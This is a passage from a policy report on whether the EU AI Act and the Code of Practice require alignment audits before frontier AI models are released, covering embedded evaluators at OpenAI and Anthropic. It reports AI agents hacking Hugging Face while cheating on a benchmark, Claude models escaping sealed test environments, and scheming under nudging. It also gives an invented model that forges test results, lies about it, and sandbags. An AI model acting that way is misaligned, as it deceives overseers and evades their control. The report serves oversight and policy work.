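# How close existing law comes to requiring alignment audits before an AI model is released

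## What a legal requirement for an alignment audit would have to say

An alignment audit examines what an AI model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. The auditor looks for goals and habits that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users, cheating on a task and hiding it, or resisting correction. The larger AI companies already voluntarily publish some version of an alignment audit with many of their new models. Governments in Europe, the United States and China have begun to regulate the release of the most capable ("frontier") models. It is hard to say how close those laws come to requiring an alignment audit, because a law can require testing, reporting or outside review without requiring anyone to examine how the model tends to behave.

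Two incidents from 2026 show why an alignment audit would have to examine how a model uses its skills, as well as how skilled it is. OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments, onto the open internet and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In both cases, the developers had set out to measure the models' hacking skill.

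### Three examinations of one model

Suppose that a developer is about to release an invented model called Heron.

A capability evaluation tests what Heron is able to do. The testers check whether it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, or break into a well-defended network. It can do neither, so it passes. In some fields this testing is becoming fairly systematic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which covers what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results informed decisions.

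For the alignment audit, the auditors place Heron in a simulated software company and give it a task it cannot finish honestly in the time allowed. In one run out of five, it forges the test results and denies it when a simulated manager asks. Most people would call that a failure, and the capability results gave no sign of it.

A compliance audit examines the company. Heron's developer had promised, in its published safety framework, to run biological and cybersecurity tests and report the results. It did both on time, so it passes, and the auditor did not need to examine Heron itself. Illinois requires this kind of audit by law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the state's SB 315, which calls for an annual "independent audit of compliance". If the developer had also promised an alignment assessment, the auditor would have checked that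 it took place, but might not have checked how Heron performed.

The line between ability and tendency is less clear in practice than Heron suggests. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested six frontier models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Several could do it when strongly nudged towards a goal, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Although the test was about deception, it measured ability. If a statute required only a "test for deception", a developer could comply by running a test like this one and never learn what the model does without the nudge.

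### What auditors do in late 2026

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, describe an alignment assessment as having two parts. The first is to check whether a model shows worrying behaviour, such as deception or reward hacking (earning a high score in a way its designers did not want), at any stage from training to use. The second is to forecast whether the methods used to align today's models will still work on more capable ones, which no test of a single model can settle.

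Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests. Auditors write a scenario in which the model could gain by misbehaving, run the model through it many times and read what it did. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic describing such tests as simulated high-stakes situations that often run to many turns of conversation. Anthropic added that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for any one team to explore. Some models can also tell a simulation from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well after release.

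Because there are so many possible scenarios, auditors increasingly hand part of the work to other AI models, which invent situations, play the other characters and sort through the transcripts. It is unclear how far auditors can trust these models. When researchers from two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. The researchers reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This was a rushed incident investigation, but an auditor working toward a release date would face much the same pressure.

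Auditors can examine more than the model's answers. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computations. A simpler method is to read its raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering.

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their work on GPT-5 included tests of scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight. For the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with its recent predecessors. But the companies' frameworks that Charnock and colleagues collected leave them room to do less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

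### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside testers mostly accessed models through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. That began to change in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. By autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company.

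Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team on October 15. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. So far only METR has terms this generous. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

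Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report show the effect of the change of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under the old terms. They had only the company's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its report on the same investigation, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some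 of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Outside readers therefore cannot check those findings.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 16, 2026, names four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, asking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms appear in Apollo's announcement, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces at length.
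- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI concedes that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff and may request redactions of non-public information, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
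- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models from the inside during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models, which matters a good deal for any comparison with a pre-release audit. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will read only about models already on the market.

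OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics soon compared the November terms with that promise. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since Transluce, a party to the deal, calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. The assessments may still find problems, but OpenAI set their limits and was free to set different ones.

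### Six things a law would have to settle

To make this practice a legal duty, a legislature would have to answer six questions. The right-hand column gives invented wording that would answer each one.

| Element | Question | A provision that would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Must the audit happen before release? | "The developer shall complete the audit before it makes the model available to the public." |
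| Object | Does the audit examine propensities, meaning what the model tends to do? | "The auditor shall test whether the model deceives users, conceals its goals or resists correction." |
| Content | Does the law specify methods, coverage and access? | "The auditor shall run every scenario in Annex 1 on the final model and shall have access to its chain of thought." |
| Independence | Who performs it? | "An auditor whom the regulator has licensed, and who has no financial tie to the developer, shall perform the audit." |
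| Pass condition | What result must the model reach? | "The model shall conceal a forbidden action in no more than one run in 10,000." |
| Consequence | Does failure bar release? | "No developer may release a model that has not passed." |

Car safety law shows that a single regime can contain all six elements. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs official approval before it sells a new type of car. In the frontal collision test, the car hits a deformable barrier at 56 kilometres an hour, with 40 per cent of its width overlapping the barrier and instrumented dummies in the front seats. The test examines how well the car protects the people in it. A laboratory designated by the approval authority runs or supervises the test. The head-injury score of each dummy may not exceed 1,000, and a type that fails cannot go on sale. American law drops one element but still has force. Manufacturers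 certify their own cars, and the government buys some afterwards to check them.

A legal requirement for an alignment audit would have to say when the audit is due, because a model can do harm before it is released. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so an audit due just before release could have come too late. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also wasn't tied to releases. It assessed the misalignment risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month window, regardless of what each company was about to launch.

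An auditor's independence has several parts, and a law could secure one while missing the rest. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will carry out alignment assessments at Anthropic under a partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce does not have that problem, but OpenAI decides which Transluce staff may enter the building.

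The voluntary arrangements are weakest on the last two elements. Their announced terms cover access, staffing and publication, and none makes a release depend on what the evaluators find. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, since OpenAI intends to show the assessors how test results inform its decisions to release a model, but they would have no say in those decisions. When METR doubted Anthropic's judgement about the early-warning threshold, it could do no more than publish its doubts.

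### Law, code and contract

The same wording has different legal force depending on the type of document it appears in. A binding law applies to every developer within its scope, including those that object, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

A voluntary code applies only to the companies that sign it. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they meet their duties under a binding law, the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The Code tells signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", but no company had to sign. The Code still has more force than an ordinary pledge, because a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way of proving that it complies with the Act.

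A contract binds only the parties, who can change it or let it lapse. OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire rest on such agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

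Contracts can also restrict the evaluator more than the developer. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

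## The EU AI Act: duties before release and the power to block a model

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based and whether or not it has signed any commitments. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to do so and, in serious cases, to demand that it withdraw the model. But no article of the Act expressly requires a developer to test how its model tends to behave, and none sets a result the model must reach.

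### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

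Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission. The duty starts as soon as the developer knows that it is developing such a model, according to the Commission's explanatory page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may itself classify the model as posing systemic risk. Recital 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also provides for a panel of independent scientists to alert the AI Office to models it has missed.

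Notification warns the Commission that a model is coming. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

### What the developer must test

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of every size and mostly require paperwork: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for companies outside the EU, a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

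The developer of Heron, the invented model that forged its test results in one run out of five, might break this rule if it ran only biological and cybersecurity tests. Article 55 contains no list of tests, so this depends on what counts as state of the art. A regulator could argue that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish alignment results with many of their new models, so an evaluation without them falls behind current practice. The developer could reply that the Act calls for standardised methods, whereas each company still designs its own alignment tests. Both readings are reasonable, and enforcement is too recent for a court to have chosen between them. The regulator's reading should become stronger as alignment testing becomes more uniform.

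### Where alignment appears in the text

The word "alignment" appears in the Act in a recital and in an annex. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. They create no duties by themselves, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Recital 110, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists possible systemic risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators attributed these concerns to "international approaches" and attached no test to them. The list still helps to settle what "systemic risk" means in Article 55, a term the Commission reads broadly. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names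 loss of control among the risks that developers must address, and adds that the rules cover risks from AI "acting outside human control".

A developer that considered only what criminals might do with its model would therefore have trouble defending that choice. But a developer could assess loss of control without an alignment audit. Heron's developer could test whether Heron can disable its monitoring or copy itself to another server, find that it can't, and conclude that the risk is low whatever Heron's tendencies are. That would be a capability evaluation, and Heron could pass it while still forging test results.

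Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", a phrase that Article 55 lacks. A recital cannot add a deadline to an article, but this one supports the natural reading of Article 55, that a developer that puts an unevaluated model on the market is in breach from the first day. The recital gives less support for independent testing. It allows testing to be internal or external, "as appropriate", so a developer can do all of it in-house. It also calls for continuous risk assessment after release, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

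Annex XI sets out what the developer must document. For models with systemic risk, this includes evaluation results and the criteria and metrics behind them (see Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex). Where applicable, it also includes a description of adversarial testing and of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means something the developer does to the model during training. Heron's developer would describe how it trained Heron to be honest and report the results of any honesty test it had used in its evaluation, but the annex does not require it to run such a test.

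### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Suppose an employee of Heron's developer reports through the whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched in 2026 that Heron forges test results.

Under Article 91, the AI Office could first request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers were insufficient, it could evaluate Heron under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It could also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

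If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Under Article 101, a developer that ignores these requests risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for models. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets a single ceiling for every offence, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent for withholding information or access. The Commission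 must hear the developer before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not with Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If Heron's developer had run no tests at all, the Commission could fine it, but could not use that clause to make it run them. To request mitigation, the Commission would first have to evaluate Heron itself and find serious cause for concern. A court might read the power more broadly, since Recital 164, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce developers' obligations in general. The power to request a withdrawal has no such gap, because the Commission only has to consider it "necessary and appropriate".

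### How much access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out the details. Under Article 2, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. They may have as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

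On paper, this access is better than what METR and Transluce have obtained by contract. With weights and internal states, alignment auditors could apply interpretability methods as well as read the model's answers. Without logs, the developer would find it harder to learn the test scenarios and train its next model to pass them. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, which matters when auditors need to run a scenario thousands of times to catch a rare failure.

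Under Article 3 of the regulation, which covers the independence of outside experts, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous twelve months, with the developer under evaluation "or any other provider". A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But a strict approach would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience, because the evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic work under such contracts. Christoph described the pool of qualified evaluators as thin in May 2026. The Commission can instead draw on its scientific panel, whose members it may appoint directly.

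Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies which tests an evaluation must include, so the Commission could carry out a thorough alignment audit or check only for dangerous capabilities.

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

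This is the closest the EU rules come to a power to block the release of a general-purpose model, but its legal basis is open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act that allow it to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 93 of the Act only allows it to "request" that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. A developer could argue that the Commission cannot use procedural rules to give itself a power to ban a product. The Court of Justice would decide, since it can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act.

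### Whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release

The Act does not clearly let the Commission evaluate unreleased models, although The Next Web's summary of its report, published when the enforcement powers took effect, stated that the Commission "can evaluate models before release" (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 does not state when an evaluation may take place. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, points out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a strict reading, the Commission cannot yet evaluate a model that is still in development.

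The Commission could argue that a finished model awaiting launch is no longer in development. It could also point out that the duty to notify starts before release, and that an order "preventing" a model from reaching the market seems to presuppose that the Commission can examine it first. The developer could answer that such an order also makes sense for a model already on sale, because it would stop further supply. It is unclear who would win. Even if the Commission did, it would have no duty to evaluate any particular model, and the developer would have no duty to delay the release until the Commission had done so.

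The exclusion matters most for models that companies run only internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because such models may fall outside these rules altogether. But Recital 115 extends incident reporting to harm caused by the "development or use" of a model with systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to report an accident during development even though the Commission had no clear right to examine the model beforehand.

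### Blocking a model and approving one

The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to stop a company that breaks the law, but does not require the office's approval before a model is released. If the office is slow to act, the model can go on sale anyway, whereas a new type of car stays off the market until the responsible authority approves it.

The AI Office may well be slow to act. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Frontier developers can release several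 models in a year.

The burden of proof differs too. To block Heron, the Commission would have to show that the developer had apparently broken the law. Heron's forging of test results in one run out of five is not in itself an infringement by the developer, so the Commission would have to argue that the developer had evaluated Heron inadequately or had done too little about a systemic risk. The developer could reply that forged software tests are a nuisance and fall well short of a systemic risk. A pass condition of, say, one run in 10,000 would leave the Commission and the developer much less to dispute.

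EU legislators have required approval for some AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, that may be built on a general-purpose model, but not for the models themselves. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, makes the Commission responsible for "pre-market conformity assessments" of certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. These assessments apply only to systems that already need a third-party check.

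The threat of a fine may still lead developers to test more carefully and to delay a model that worries them. A company that could lose billions of euros has good reason to keep evidence that it took the risks seriously. But under the Act, the developer decides whether to release a model, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers within a month of gaining them. On August 24, 2026, it sent developers requests headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The legal news site Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from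 EU on safety, transparency measures*. August 29 was a Saturday, and the date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Most of the requests had little to do with alignment. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent questions about training-data summaries and copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries. A separate set of requests, whose recipients included developers of the world's most advanced models, concerned safety and security. In these, the Commission asked about monitoring after release and about independent external evaluations, which the Act does not clearly require. It asked what access the external evaluators had received and what the companies had done about their advice, according to the testing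 company Nemko in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

Developers can be fined under Article 101 for failing to comply with a "simple" request about an AI model, but according to Mondaq, companies have no obligation to answer simple requests about AI systems.

In November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising reporting by the news site Rapporteur). The last question bears directly on alignment audits because auditors often rely on a model's chain of thought to learn why it did something. If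 that text becomes less informative, they may miss deception they would have caught in an earlier model.

So far, the Commission has relied on the companies' own answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results, and to use the full range of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission has started to gather the expertise it would need. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise the AI Office on model testing and other matters.

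### What the AI Omnibus left unchanged

The AI Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the enforcement date for general-purpose models at August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

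Two changes in the Omnibus could affect how the AI Office supervises models. The Omnibus gave the office more AI systems to supervise, so its small staff will have to split their time between those systems and models. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted by the Commission itself. The European Parliament and Council explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains the EU's most detailed provisions on testing for misalignment, therefore remains voluntary.

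## The EU Code of Practice: testing for misalignment before release

The Code of Practice comes much closer to requiring an alignment audit than the AI Act does. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter agree to assess the risk of humans losing control of their most capable models before releasing them. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. But the chapter does not prescribe a specific test for misalignment, and a developer could read one of its key sentences as permission to test only a model's capabilities.

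### Who has signed, and what signing changes

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that developers can use it to show they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Even so, according to the Code's stated objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing helps in practice because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company is keeping to the Code. A company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code, so the Code is a benchmark even for developers that rejected it. The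 European Commission warns that such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with misalignment. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the Code. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the Safety and Security chapter would cover. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

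A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to sign the new version. A company could therefore decline to sign a version that added a compulsory test for deception.

### Loss of control as a compulsory subject

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before they put a model on the market. Under Measure 2.1, the developer first draws up its own list of the systemic risks that the model might pose. It must then add four risks from Appendix 1.4, whether or not it thinks they apply:

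- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model

Appendix 1.4 adds that loss of control may arise from causes such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking. Under the Act alone, a developer might try to argue that its model poses no such risk and say little more. The Code would require the developer of Heron, the invented model that forged its test results, to write scenarios of how people could lose control of Heron, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

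Appendix 1.3.2 contains a longer list of tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk. It includes misalignment with human intent, using abilities in harmful ways (for instance to deceive), "lawlessness", power-seeking and "colluding" with other AI models. It also includes more familiar faults, such as hallucination and discriminatory bias. Heron would fit at least two entries, since it did something its developer had not intended and then deceived a manager about it.

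But developers use this list to identify risks, and it doesn't require them to test for each entry. Heron's developer could consider whether Heron seeks power, decide there is no reason to think so, and not test for it.

The Code does distinguish between ability and tendency. Appendix 1.3.1 lists the abilities to deceive, to evade human oversight and to recognise an evaluation as capabilities, and puts the tendency to deceive in a separate list of propensities. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. A model that forges results at a steady rate whenever it is short of time seems to meet this definition, although Heron's developer might say that one run in five is not systematic.

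### What "and/or" leaves open

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" for each risk. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools.

The word "and" would have required every signatory to test its model's propensities, but "and/or" lets a developer argue that testing any one of the four listed items is enough. The drafters may have chosen "and/or" simply because the same sentence has to cover all four compulsory risks. In a test for help with biological weapons, the model's ability matters most because the malicious intent comes from the user. For loss of control, however, the wording leaves the same gap as the Act, because Heron's developer could test only whether Heron is able to escape control.

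Several other provisions count against that reading. The evaluation methods must be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and a test of ability alone hardly seems appropriate for a risk that Appendix 1.4 traces to misalignment and deception. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, partly to find "unexpected behaviours", and testers who gave Heron long software tasks without a fixed script might well catch it forging results. Under one of the recitals, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Model Report that the developer gives the AI Office must also describe the model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", here joined by "and".

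The narrow reading works best for a weak model, because a model's tendencies matter less for this particular risk if it has no realistic means of escaping control. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed. A developer whose models have done such things can't easily base its assessment on what they are unable to do. It has to argue that they are unlikely to escape control or that its safeguards would stop them, and at least the first argument requires evidence about how the models behave. So frontier developers should find it harder and harder to rely on the narrow reading of "and/or", even if nobody changes the text.

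Appendix 3.3 can also require alignment testing. When a developer relies on a safety measure to conclude that a risk is acceptable, its evaluations must check how well that measure works, including when someone is trying to defeat it. The Code's examples of safety measures include changing a model's behaviour through further training. So if Heron's developer argued that the model was safe because it had been trained to be honest, the developer would have to test whether the training had worked. A developer that relied entirely on outside monitoring of the model would have to test the monitoring instead.

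### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 sets quality standards for evaluations, and most of them suit an alignment audit well. These standards apply to the full assessment before release. During development, signatories only have to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at times they choose, and these don't have to meet the Appendix 3 standards. A model that a company is already using internally may therefore have had only the lighter evaluations.

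A full evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test setting. The glossary suggests several ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating the test under different conditions and reading transcripts closely. It gives no figure for "large enough", although a small sample can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model forges its results in one run in 1,000, a developer that tests it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of seeing no forgery. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a forgery.

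External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This is much harder to achieve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Under the glossary, a developer may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. Heron's developer could candidly describe its simulated software company, including any clues that Heron might use to recognize the simulation, and claim to have met the standard. The AI Office would then at least know how much weight to give the result. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office also met with signatories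 in July and discussed how information about models in real use could complement the tests before release.

A test is reproducible if others can repeat it with the same inputs, code and conditions and get consistent results. A developer can show this by letting outsiders rerun the test or by giving the AI Office the test data and code.

### Deception as an obstacle to testing

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out the full range of what a model can do. Testers might give the model more time to think, better tools or additional training. They must use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". The text gives sandbagging as an example, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

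This is the most direct instruction about deception in the testing rules, but its purpose is to keep the measurements accurate. Suppose Heron gives wrong answers on a biology test because it has learned that high scores lead developers to restrict it. Its developer could retrain a copy until it answered as well as it could, and record the higher score. The biology result would then be sound, but the developer would not have learned how often Heron misleads people in ordinary use, and Appendix 3.2 would not require the developer to find out.

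Elicitation that pushes a model as hard as possible is a sensible way to measure its abilities, but it can mislead when testers are measuring a tendency, because a model that schemes under a strong push may never do so without one. Apollo Research's 2024 tests had this problem. A second instruction in Appendix 3.2 is more useful here. It requires testers to match the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent tools and surrounding software. If customers will run Heron as a programming agent overnight with little supervision, testers should run it that way too.

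### Access, people and time

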